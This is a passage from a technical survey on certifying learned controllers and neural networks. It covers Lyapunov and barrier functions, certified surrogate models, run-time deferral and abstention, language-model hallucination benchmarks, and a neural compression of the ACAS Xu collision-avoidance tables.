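For most machines nobody knows a suitable $V$, so researchers train a second network to serve as one. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the following loop:

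1. Train the controller to imitate a standard linear controller designed for small deviations from the target.
2. Train $V$ to fall under that controller.
3. Train both together, with a gradient search that looks for states where $V$ rises.
4. Divide the box into cells and use mixed-integer programming to bound the largest possible rise of $V$ in each. A cell passes if the bound is negative.
5. If any cell fails, add the verifier's counterexamples to the training data and return to step 3.

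Once every cell passes, the researchers extend the box outwards ring by ring, without retraining, until a ring fails. They tested this on an inverted pendulum and on a vehicle that follows a circular path, each with two state variables. The controllers had 177 parameters. The table compares results for a structured network for $V$ and a quadratic function, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Form of $V$ | Certified area in the training box | After expansion | Total time |
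|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (box area 576) | Network | 132 | 821 | 259 s |
| Pendulum | Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 159 s |
| Path following (box area 36) | Network | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Path following | Quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |

The network did much better on the pendulum, but on the path-following task the quadratic formula ended with more than twice the network's area. The pendulum is also an easy case, since its motor can exert about eight times gravity's maximum torque.

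The shape of $V$ accounts for part of the difference. The structured network keeps $V$ between two multiples of the squared distance from the target, and bringing these limits closer together makes the sublevel sets of $V$ rounder. In single runs on the pendulum, this raised the certified share of the training box from 11% to 45%. However, limits that are too tight may rule out every valid $V$. In the two-variable example, a circle would fill 79% of the box, but the squared distance from the target rises in the step from $(0,1)$ to $(1.5,0)$, so it cannot serve as $V$.

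Close to the target, $V$ hardly changes from one step to the next, and numerical checks become unreliable. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the check, so they have not proved that the system converges exactly to the target. Under further conditions, a check with this exclusion can show that the system ends up near the target.

### How far the proofs reach

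The largest regions come from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which treats motion as continuous. The verifier therefore checks the rate of change of $V$ instead of its change per step, and it must also show that the system can't cross the edge of the box from inside the sublevel set.

Their training draws on a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function that is zero at the target and approaches 1 at the exact edge of the region of attraction. The first stage trains $V$ to resemble this function, using some points inside the current estimate of the region and others where $V$ is close to 1. It also enlarges the training box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories visit. The second stage removes counterexamples.

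The choice of training points matters because a region of attraction can be a tiny part of the training box. For a cart that balances a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the box, and training on random points never produced a certifiable controller. The full method certified a region with about 330 times the volume of the best earlier result, which came from a method that succeeded in only one run out of five.

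The strength of the evidence falls as the number of state variables grows:

| System | State variables | Evidence | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four systems, six settings | 2 | Full proof | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Full proof | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that the system cannot leave one sublevel set; attacks found no violation elsewhere | 58 hours |
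| Two other aircraft models | 6 | Attacks found no violation | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | More than a million simulated flights converged | – |

On the two-variable systems, the older solver dReal took between 30 and 10,000 times as long. For the 12-variable quadrotor, the estimated region is very large, but longer attacks often still found states where $V$ rises, so its $V$ is not a valid certificate for that region, regardless of the simulation results. After the first training stage alone, the controllers for the cart and the planar quadrotor also passed the simulation test in every run but failed under attack in every run.

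### A statistical region

*SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) gives up proof to handle higher-dimensional systems. It estimates the highest rate of change of $V$ within a candidate sublevel set, excluding a small inner set that must be certified separately. If that highest rate is negative, $V$ decreases everywhere in the sublevel set outside the inner set.

The software starts many searches at random states, and each moves towards higher rates with random noise added to its path. It then fits a distribution to the highest result from each batch of searches, as Knuth and colleagues did to estimate Lipschitz constants. Repeating the fit on resampled maxima gives a confidence bound for the distribution's upper limit. SCORE accepts the region if this bound is below zero and the distribution fits the data.

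On a standard two-variable system, an exact algebraic method certified 95% of the true region of attraction. With the same $V$, SCORE accepted 83% at a nominal confidence of 99%. With its own simpler $V$, it accepted 37%, so changing $V$ shrank the accepted region more than switching from proof to statistics did.

SCORE also handled a system with 500 variables within ten minutes, while the exact methods in the comparison reached only 2 to 20 variables. But the 500-variable system was linear and stable by construction, so it converges from every starting state, and a standard eigenvalue calculation can confirm this quickly even at that size. The test shows that SCORE is fast, but not that its acceptances are reliable, because any region it accepted would have been correct.

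The stated 99.99% confidence also depends on the assumptions that the searches ran long enough to settle into their long-run distribution and that the highest point is an isolated peak of regular shape rather than a plateau. Zanotta and colleagues call the result a conditional certificate because a good fit to the data proves neither assumption. Randomized smoothing gives a stronger guarantee here, since its error probability holds for any network. SCORE's bound, like those estimated Lipschitz constants, can be too low if every search misses a narrow spike.

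### Barrier functions

Some requirements only concern what a system must avoid. A barrier function $B$ marks out a set of states, all of them safe, where $B(x)\le0$. For some constant $\gamma\ge0$, it must satisfy

$$B(x')\le\gamma B(x)\quad\text{whenever } B(x)\le0$$

The right-hand side is then at most zero, so the next state also lies in the set, and the system never leaves it. A barrier function doesn't require the system to converge, so it suits a drone that may fly anywhere as long as it avoids buildings.

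Learned barrier functions often satisfy the barrier inequality only in some places. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, give an algorithm that recovers a usable part. It first finds states where the inequality provably holds, then looks for a connected piece of the set $B\le0$ that lies entirely among them. It must also rule out jumps from this piece to another. If $B\le0$ holds from $-1$ to 1 and again from 3 to 4, a step from 0.9 to 3.5 satisfies the inequality but may end in an unsafe state. The algorithm therefore checks that $B$ is positive at every state outside the piece that the system might reach from it in one step.

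The method requires a barrier network with a single hidden layer and also uses a ReLU network to model the machine's motion. The result holds for the real machine only if this second network models its motion accurately enough.

### Networks that replace a model

Engineers train networks to stand in for models that are slow to run or hard to analyse. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, certify such a surrogate $N$ by proving a limit on its error over a whole region $X$:

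$$\|f(x)-N(x)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

Here $f$ is the original model. The true next state is then always $N(x)+d$ for some disturbance $d$ no larger than $\varepsilon$. If engineers prove a property of the surrogate for every such disturbance, the property also holds for the original model as long as the system stays in $X$.

Suppose a surrogate computes $0.5x+x^3$ with an error of at most 0.05. From any state within a distance $r$ of the target, the true next state lies within $0.5r+r^3+0.05$ of it. For $r=0.65$ this bound is 0.6496, so the system stays within 0.65. The error shrinks the region's radius from 0.707 to about 0.65, and the system is now only guaranteed to settle within about 0.1 of the target. With an error of 0.14, no region can be certified this way, because $0.5r-r^3$ would have to reach 0.14 and it is never more than 0.136.

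The tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a general version. The system stays in the sublevel set of $V$ at level $\rho$ if each step removes at least a fraction $\kappa$ of $V$, no step leaves the box, and the disturbance adds at most $\nu$, where $\nu\le\kappa\rho$.

To prove the error limit, Mathiesen and colleagues divide the region into boxes and replace $f$ in each box with its tangent at the centre, plus a bound on how far $f$ departs from the tangent. For $f(x)=0.5x+x^3$ between 0.4 and 0.6, that bound is 0.018. Halving the box reduces it to 0.0045 or less. A verifier compares the network with the tangent. If it reports a violation at some point, the software evaluates $f$ itself there. If the violation is real, the software marks the box as uncertifiable. Otherwise, it splits the box further. The software treats each output separately, so an output that depends linearly on the inputs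 needs few splits or none.

The researchers tested surrogates with three hidden layers of 64 neurons on ten systems and certified the entire region for all ten, while dReal timed out after an hour on eight of them.

| System | Variables | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.35 s | 235 s |
| Water tank | 1 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Non-Lipschitz field 1 | 1 | 2.14 s | over 1 h |
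| Exponential | 2 | 3.92 s | over 1 h |
| Non-Lipschitz field 2 | 2 | 11.93 s | over 1 h |
| Jet engine | 2 | 19.27 s | over 1 h |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 48.76 s | over 1 h |
| Two-dimensional sine | 2 | 69.06 s | over 1 h |
| Steam governor | 3 | 69.47 s | over 1 h |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 94.51 s | over 1 h |

Another network predicted 50 future states at once. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045, well below the tolerance of 0.1. The verifier still found 29 counterexamples. It certified 99.03% of the region in under three minutes, and Mathiesen and colleagues suggest excluding the rest. For a controlled system, this requires a forward-invariant set that avoids the uncertified parts, because the guarantee no longer holds once the system enters one of them.

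The method can also compare two networks. The researchers compressed a network trained on a chaotic system from 4.2 million parameters to 67,000, and proved that the two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.6. The proof took 89 hours and used about 3.5 million boxes.

Kernel-based error bounds can also come from theory. *Kernel-based error bounds of bilinear Koopman surrogate models for nonlinear data-driven control* (2025) proves that if a controller stabilises a certain data-driven surrogate for every error within the bound, it also stabilises the original system. The theorem shows that the constants in the bound exist, but engineers need their values to calculate a region.

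### Networks that replace a slow controller

Model predictive control plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, carries out the first action, and then plans again. This can be too slow for small onboard computers. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) train a network to imitate the planner and treat the difference between the network's actions and the planner's as a disturbance.

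The researchers choose the permitted error $\varepsilon$ first and design the planner to tolerate it. If the next state changes by at most $L_u$ per unit of action and $L_x$ per unit of state, the real system can differ from the plan after $n$ steps by up to

$$\frac{L_x^n-1}{L_x-1}\,L_u\varepsilon$$

The planner keeps at least this margin from every limit on the state. With $L_x=1.1$ and $L_u\varepsilon=0.01$, the margin is 0.16 after 10 steps and 0.57 after 20, so a long planning horizon can leave no feasible plan.

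The network must then stay within $\varepsilon$ of the planner everywhere. The proof uses the familiar argument from labelled points and Lipschitz constants. The planner supplies the labels, so engineers can generate as many as they have time to compute. However, a planner's action can change abruptly where a different limit becomes binding, so each state needs a training point that is near enough and on the same smooth piece. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense data does not ensure this and that engineers must choose the spacing heuristically. The guarantee holds only if that spacing is adequate and the Lipschitz bounds, which may be estimated numerically, are correct.

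### Plant models, noise and sensors

All these regions depend on a description of the plant, the physical system under control. The table lists the main assumptions.

| Work | Plant model | Disturbances covered | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Known equations, in steps of 0.05 s | None | Neighbourhood of the target excluded |
| Li and colleagues (two-stage training) | Known equations | None | Small inner set excluded |
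| Zanotta and colleagues | Known equations | None | Thorough sampling, isolated peak |
| Vaisi and colleagues | A ReLU network | None | One hidden layer in $B$ |
| Mathiesen and colleagues | Known linear bounds on the model | Bounded, if included in those bounds | System stays in the region |
| Alsmeier and colleagues | Known smooth equations | Bounded random noise | Suitable training point near every state |

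A modest error in the plant model can make a certificate false. In the one-variable example, suppose the machine really moves to $2.2x+x^3+u$, with one coefficient 10% higher than its makers believed. With the same controller, the next state is $0.7x+x^3$, and the true region of attraction shrinks from 0.707 to 0.548. A machine that starts at 0.6, well inside the certified interval, moves to 0.636 and then diverges. Even when the equations are correct, the verifier may receive only an approximation of them. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, for example, model their pendulum in steps of a twentieth of a second, treating its speed and acceleration as constant within each step, and their proof applies to that simplified motion.

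Noise limits matter too, because one disturbance above the limit can push the system out of its region. Alsmeier and colleagues also require the noise to be independent from one step to the next, which wind gusts are not. Their proof relies on the noise being continuously distributed, which ensures with probability 1 that the system never lands exactly on a state where the planner's action changes abruptly.

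Most of the proofs also assume that the controller receives the exact state, although Alsmeier and colleagues include measurement noise among their disturbances. If the sensor in the one-variable example always reads 0.1 too low, the action is off by 0.15 at every step, which exceeds 0.136, the most that any region can tolerate. The machine's state then diverges from every starting point in the certified interval, including the target.

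## Deciding at run time whether to answer or defer

Software can decide whether a certificate covers a new input by checking whether the input falls inside a region certified in advance, running a verifier on the input, or using a network with the check built in. These methods take anywhere from a fraction of a millisecond to many seconds.

### Looking the input up

For a component with few inputs, a lookup costs almost nothing. A box needs two comparisons per input, and a sublevel set needs one evaluation of $V$. If the region is a union of balls, the software calculates the distance from the input to each stored centre and compares it with that ball's radius. With 10,000 balls and small colour images, this takes about 31 million subtractions, a fraction of a second's work. (The collision-avoidance hybrid stores the exceptions instead.)

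For images, the system would defer nearly every time, because a new photograph almost never lies within 8/255 of a stored one. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) instead compare internal representations, the lists of numbers in a network's next-to-last layer. Their classifier gives a new input the label of the nearest stored example if that example lies within a distance $\tau$, and otherwise outputs "don't know".

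Balcan and colleagues analysed an attacker who can move the representation any distance, but only in a random direction. A classifier that must always answer has to divide the whole space among its labels. They prove that for at least one class, the attack then succeeds about half the time or more on almost every example. If the classifier can abstain, the attacker has to land within $\tau$ of a stored example from another class. A random line in a high-dimensional space rarely passes that close to one, so the attack almost always fails if the classes are well separated. Real attackers can often choose their direction, so the theorem supports abstaining but does not certify this lookup.

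### Running a verifier on the arriving input

The second test tries to prove that the label is the same throughout a ball centred on the arriving input $x$. It needs no stored region, because $R$ is the set of inputs on which the proof succeeds.

Verifying each input at run time adds delay. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) cites median times from 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds per input for small image classifiers. A system with a deadline can defer whenever the verifier times out.

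Exact verification is usually infeasible for language models, so *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) estimates the share of nearby inputs that leave the output unchanged. A share of 99.9% can be reassuring if the changes to the input are random noise, but an attacker needs to find only one input in the other 0.1%.

### A network with a "no answer" class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the check into the network. Their design, the GloRo network, has one more output than there are labels. Let $y_i$ be the score of label $i$, and let $K_i$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that score under the Euclidean distance. If $j$ is the label with the highest score, the additional output is

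$$y_\bot=\max_{i\ne j}\big(y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\big)$$

Within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the input, $y_j$ can fall by at most $K_j\varepsilon$, and the score $y_i$ of any other class can rise by at most $K_i\varepsilon$. If $y_j$ exceeds $y_\bot$, no other class can score higher within that distance, so the network answers $j$. Otherwise it gives no answer.

Suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 3, and every $K_i$ is 2. For $\varepsilon=0.3$, the lower score becomes $3+4\times0.3=4.2$, which is still below 5, so the network answers. For $\varepsilon=0.6$, it becomes 5.4, which is above 5, so the network defers.

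No training example carries the label "no answer", so ordinary training penalises the network each time it defers. The penalty pushes the network's Lipschitz constants down, and Leino and colleagues found bounds on them several orders of magnitude smaller than in ordinary networks. The software computes the constants once, after training, so the check adds only a few operations per label, based on the times for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

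| Method | Whole test set | Average per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 0.4 s | 0.04 ms | Proof |
| BCP (Lipschitz bounds for each input) | 5.8 s | 0.6 ms | Proof |
| KW (linear-programming bounds) | 2,515.6 s | 0.25 s | Proof |
| Randomized smoothing | 36,845.5 s | 3.7 s | Statistical |

KW ran on a different graphics card from the others. The averages also come from processing images in batches, so a single image may take longer.

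This approach reduces accuracy. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or 0.141, the GloRo network gave a correct and certified label for 58.4% of the images, compared with 64.2% for smoothing. Without the check, the GloRo network was right on 77.0%, while an ordinary network was right on 85.7%. Some of the deferrals are unnecessary because the product of layer norms is a loose bound. Leino and colleagues estimate that the tightest possible bound would raise the 58.4% to about 64%. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) reduces deferrals by requiring only that a group of top-scoring labels stays on top, which is enough if confusing labels within the group does no harm.

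The software that performs the check can also contain bugs. Tobler and colleagues found two in the code that Leino and colleagues released. One made the code certify any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, and a simple search finds inputs that produce such scores. The other made it underestimate the Lipschitz constants of networks with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues rescaled two layers of an ordinary digit classifier, leaving its behaviour essentially unchanged. With the rescaled network, 98.42% of 10,000 test digits were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58, but attacks changed the label within that radius for 8,682 of the certified digits.

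They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. It calculates with exact fractions and takes about 8 milliseconds per input, including reading and printing, whatever the size of the network. At a radius of 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the test digits, compared with 95.76% for the unverified code. The replacement handles only simple fully connected networks, and the CIFAR-10 network gave correct and certified labels for just 35.95% of images. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports that unverified checks of this kind take milliseconds per input and that researchers have recently applied them to models with a billion parameters.

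### What a test on the arriving input proves

Suppose an attacker, or a dirty lens, has changed an original input $x_0$ into $x$. The system receives only $x$. It checks that $f$ gives the same label everywhere in the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. If the change was no larger than $r$, then

$$\|x-x_0\|\le r\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_0\in B(x,r)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x)=f(x_0)$$

The answer is therefore the one the network would have given to the original, even though nobody knows what the original was.

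This does not prove that $f(x_0)$ is correct. The software also can't check that the change was smaller than $r$, because it has no access to $x_0$. And a constant label doesn't mean the input is meaningful, since a network can give the same label throughout a ball around random noise.

The result does limit what an attacker can achieve. If the network alone is wrong on 5% of untampered inputs, changes of up to $r$ cannot make the system answer wrongly on more than 5%. Without an attack, the system may answer wrongly on fewer inputs, say 1%, because it defers on most of those the network would get wrong. The guaranteed limit is still 5%, because an attacker can sometimes move one of these deferred inputs away from the decision boundary, so that it passes the test with its wrong label.

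Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, prove a more general version. Take each input's distance to the nearest input with a different label, and count it as negative if the network's own label is wrong. Let $F(t)$ be the share of inputs for which this number is below $t$. If the system defers within a distance $\gamma$ of a decision boundary, it fails to give a correct answer on a share $F(\gamma)$ of untampered inputs. An attacker who can move inputs by up to $\varepsilon$ can cause wrong answers on at most $F(\varepsilon-\gamma)$. For example, if $F(0)=5\%$, $F(\varepsilon/2)=12\%$ and $F(\varepsilon)=25\%$:

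| Deferral distance $\gamma$ | Untampered inputs wrong or deferred | Wrong answers under attack, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% |
| $\varepsilon/2$ | 12% | 12% |
| $\varepsilon$ | 25% | 5% |

Measuring the exact distance to the boundary is usually infeasible for a deep network. Laidlaw and Feizi instead attack each arriving input and defer if the attack succeeds. This is slow, and a failed attack does not prove that the input is far from the boundary. Using a certified lower bound on the distance, like the one in a GloRo network, keeps the limit on wrong answers valid but makes the system defer more often.

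### The trade-off between abstaining and accuracy

In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that, with two classes, the same trade-off holds for any choice of where to abstain. If the decision boundary stays fixed, enlarging the region where the classifier abstains always raises the nominal error, which is the share of untampered inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. It also always lowers the adversarial error, which is the share of tampered inputs that the classifier answers wrongly.

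Nominal error rises because of how it is defined. An input that the classifier would get wrong counts as an error even if the classifier abstains, so abstaining can add errors but never remove them. Abstaining cannot raise the share of untampered inputs that receive a wrong answer. Makers therefore lose coverage, and how much that matters depends on the fallback.

The adversarial error assigns no penalty to abstaining on a tampered input. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that if a car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may need to intervene. They tested a digit classifier that rejected only 1.82% of untampered images and scored well on the usual measures for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Yet changes of at most 0.02 per pixel could make it reject 99.3% of the images. An attacker could use such changes to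 force deferrals.

Chen and colleagues propose penalizing rejection less as the change to the input grows. In one version, the penalty for rejecting an input altered by $r$ is $1-r/\varepsilon$ times the penalty for a wrong answer. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, this factor is 0.95 for a change of 0.02 and 0.25 for a change of 0.3. The rationale is that a classifier should handle small changes but may reasonably reject large ones.

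### Errors and workload of the whole system

Let $c$ be the coverage, $e_R$ the component's error rate on the inputs it answers, and $e_F$ the fallback's error rate on the inputs it receives. The whole system's error rate is

$$E=c\,e_R+(1-c)\,e_F$$

If the region covers 90% of cases, the component makes no errors inside it and the fallback errs 1% of the time, then $E=0.9\times0+0.1\times0.01=0.1\%$. A service with 10,000 cases a day makes 10 errors and sends 1,000 cases to the fallback. If the fallback is a person who needs three minutes per case, those cases take 50 hours of work a day.

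Small changes to these assumptions have large effects:

| Coverage | Component's error rate | Fallback's error rate | Total error | Errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.55% | 55 |
| 90% | 0 | 5% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 50% | 0 | 1% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 0% | – | 1% | 1% | 100 |

The second row is more realistic if the certificate proves only that the label doesn't change. The third row matters because deferred cases are often the hard ones. A reviewer who errs on 1% of all cases may err on 5% of those that the component defers, so makers should measure the fallback's error rate on deferred cases.

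### When deferring pays

Chow's rule compares the costs of answering and deferring. Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_e$, deferring costs $C_d$ and a correct answer costs nothing. If the component's answer is correct with probability $p$, answering costs $(1-p)C_e$ on average. It is the cheaper option if

$$p>1-\frac{C_d}{C_e}$$

The cost of deferring, $C_d$, should include the fallback's own errors. If an error costs \$1,000, a review costs \$5 and the reviewer errs 1% of the time, then $C_d=5+0.01\times1000=\$15$. The component should then answer if $p$, the probability that its answer is correct, exceeds 98.5%. If deferring costs at least as much as an error, deferring is never the better choice.

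Inside a region where the answer is proved correct, $p$ is 1, so answering always costs less than deferring. A proof that the label is constant does not give a value for $p$. Outside the region, a certified system can defer when Chow's rule would have it answer. For example, if the verifier times out on an input whose true $p$ is 99.5%, answering would cost \$5 on average, while deferring costs \$15. The extra \$10 pays for a guarantee that does not depend on an estimate of $p$.

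### Comparing the learned answer with the fallback's

If there is time to compute both answers, the system can choose the one with the better error bound. Katende (2026), in *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty*, applies this to problems such as locating a hidden heat source from temperature measurements. A conventional method provides a baseline solution and a neural network provides another. Each receives an error bound

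$$R=C\,(d+q+b+\delta)^s$$

where $d$ measures the mismatch with the data, $q$ the violation of the physical equations, $b$ the violation of the boundary conditions and $\delta$ the noise. The constants $C$ and $s$ describe how strongly such mismatches can distort the solution. The selector keeps the learned solution only if its bound is no worse than the baseline's, plus an optional tolerance.

If both bounds are valid, the selected solution's error is at most the baseline's bound plus the tolerance. In one example, the learned solution's bound is 4.930 and the baseline's is 5.375, so the selector keeps the learned solution. In another, the learned solution's bound is 7.922 and the baseline's is 6.520, so the selector returns the baseline.

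Katende calls this the no-harm principle, but the selected solution can still be worse than the baseline. For example, a baseline with an error bound of 5.375 may have a true error of 1, while a learned solution selected for its lower bound of 4.930 has a true error of 4.5. The selector can also reject a learned solution that is more accurate than the baseline, as it did in a tomography test.

The bounds also depend on an assumption about the problem's stability, which supplies $C$ and $s$. With no tolerance, a wrong $C$ would not change the choice, because it scales both bounds equally, but it could make both bounds false. The numerical tests used a modified bound, with adjustable weights and a term for unfinished training, that the theorem does not directly cover.

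*Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) shows how much time running two methods can add. It tests learned updates to a network already in use and keeps the existing network if an update fails. The existing network alone took 41.6 milliseconds per call. With one type of update, running the existing network, the update and the test took about 142 milliseconds in total, including only about 10 for the test.

### Small networks that software can analyse

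In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon use small networks for the easy cases. Their system makes yes-or-no decisions with one large network and up to three small ones, and outputs "yes" if any of them does. Software can convert a small network into a decision diagram, a compact flowchart that allows exact answers to questions such as whether gender can affect the result. When a small network outputs "yes", the system's decision has any properties proved for that network. The system flags other decisions for further checks.

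Brassart and Simon report that the method can formally analyse over 94% of decisions. That figure covers only "yes" decisions on the best of four datasets, which concerns people's incomes. On the worst dataset, the figure was 75%. A "no" requires every network, including the large one, to output "no", so the small networks alone cannot explain it.

A decision that software can analyse may also be wrong. On the income dataset, only 77% of the system's "yes" decisions were correct, and the large network cannot override a small one. Conversion time may be another obstacle. Converting a network with ten hidden neurons took 3.5 seconds with 15 yes-or-no inputs and 45 minutes with 25. The income dataset has 113 such inputs, so converting a network that uses all of them could take far longer.

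### Switching while the backup can still recover

A controller must defer before something goes wrong, because by then the backup may be unable to recover the machine. Run-time assurance monitors a complex controller and switches to a simpler, trusted one in time. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The monitor allows the complex controller's action only if the backup could still recover from the state that follows.

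The one-variable machine from the previous section shows why the monitor has to look ahead. It moves from $x$ to $2x+x^3+u$, and the backup action $u=-1.5x$ is certified for $|x|<0.7$. Suppose the machine is at 0.6 and a learned controller proposes $u=-0.6$. The next state would be 0.816, and the backup could not return the machine to the certified region from there. A monitor that checked only the current state would allow the action, because 0.6 is inside the region. A monitor that predicts the next state rejects it and applies the backup action, $u=-0.9$, which moves the machine to 0.516.

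If the machine starts inside the region and the monitor applies this rule at every step, the machine never leaves the region. The proof assumes a correct plant model, a margin for disturbances and a certified region for the backup. It assumes nothing about the learned controller, which may be a network too large for any verifier to check. The proof covers only safety, so a poor learned controller could trigger the backup constantly and never complete its task.

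The longer a check takes, the earlier the system must switch to the backup. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. Until the next check finishes, the learned controller might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. If checks finish every 0.1 seconds, the backup has to take over when an obstacle is about 43 metres away. If a check took 7.3 seconds, the slowest median time that Tobler and colleagues cite, the distance would be about 400 metres. A human backup adds more delay, since a driver who needs five seconds to take over travels 100 metres at the original speed before braking.

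### Triggers without a certificate

Most systems that can defer use simpler triggers. With a confidence threshold, the system converts the network's scores into numbers that sum to 1 and accepts the answer if the highest number exceeds, say, 0.9. This takes almost no compute, but a confidence of 0.9 does not mean that the answer is right 90% of the time. Developers can measure accuracy above the threshold on held-out data, and conformal methods can turn such measurements into a guarantee that holds on average over similar inputs.

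Novelty detectors defer on inputs that look unlike the training data, such as those with few training examples nearby. They can catch the random noise that passes a test for a constant label. But a network can be wrong on a familiar-looking input and right on an unusual one, so novelty is only indirect evidence of error. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that many detectors failed against attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together.

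They also trained a classifier, called CARL, with its own "abstain" class. CARL learns this class from examples, whereas a GloRo network calculates its additional output from a bound. CARL made fewer errors than the method of deferring near the boundary, with and without attacks, and usually abstained on pure noise. The evidence for its robustness is that six kinds of attack seldom succeeded, but a better attack might still succeed.

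Language models abstain by generating a reply such as "I don't know", also without a certificate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The main score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but not refusals. The testing firm, Artificial Analysis, reported in its announcement (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

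The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The October figures below accompany Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figure comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
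|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly. The one with a rate of 59% answers another 24% wrongly, so about 72% of its answers are right. The one with a rate of 4% answers fewer than 2% wrongly, so about 97% of its answers are right. The rate alone can mislead, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Carbon had the highest overall score on the test in October, although Argon guessed less often.

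## A complete example: aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry TCAS II, which advises pilots how to avoid a nearby aircraft but often raises false alarms. Its intended successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. ACAS Xa, for crewed aircraft, advises on climbing and descending, and ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also advises on turning. Both take their advice from tables that engineers compute in advance. Researchers trying to fit those tables into an aircraft's memory developed a hybrid of neural networks and a small table, known as a Safety Net.

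### How the tables arise, and why they don't fit

Each entry in the horizontal table describes one possible encounter, or state. The state consists of the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The advice can be "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" or "strong right".

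Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how a program computes the scores. The designers set a reward $R(s,a)$ for giving advice $a$ in state $s$. It includes penalties for near collisions, for alerts and for reversing earlier advice. They also estimate the probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that the aircraft will be in state $s'$ a second later. The program then repeats this update for every state until the scores settle:

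$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. In flight, the system gives the advice with the highest score. The table therefore balances the risk of a collision against false alarms, and does not rule out collisions.

Each additional variable multiplies the number of states. The ACAS Xu tables studied in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) have 10 values for the time, 41 for the distance, 39 for each angle and 12 for each speed, which makes about 90 million states and 944 MB for each of the five possible previous pieces of advice. These tables are already reduced. According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw scores take hundreds of gigabytes, and an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to run the system, about eight times the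 512 MB of a current flight computer.

### Networks as a form of compression

The networks that Katz and colleagues verified were an early attempt to solve this problem. There are 45, one for each combination of previous advice and time interval, and together they take up less than 3 MB.

The networks match the tables much less closely where it matters most. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables and found that they agreed on 92% to 99% of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where it calls for a turn. "Clear of conflict" fills most of the table, so a high average agreement can hide this weakness.

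### The hybrid of 2021

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the networks but added a stored extract of the table for the places where the networks might be wrong. To limit the work, they assumed that both aircraft were at the same altitude and flew at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, so only the distance and the two angles could vary. The table's grid lines divide this space into 304,000 boxes, compared with 36.8 million if the speeds also varied.

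A box passed if a verifier proved that, everywhere inside it, the network could output only advice that the table allowed for that box, based on its corners. If every corner had "strong left", for example, the network had to give "strong left" throughout the box. If some corners had "strong left" and the others had "weak left", either was acceptable.

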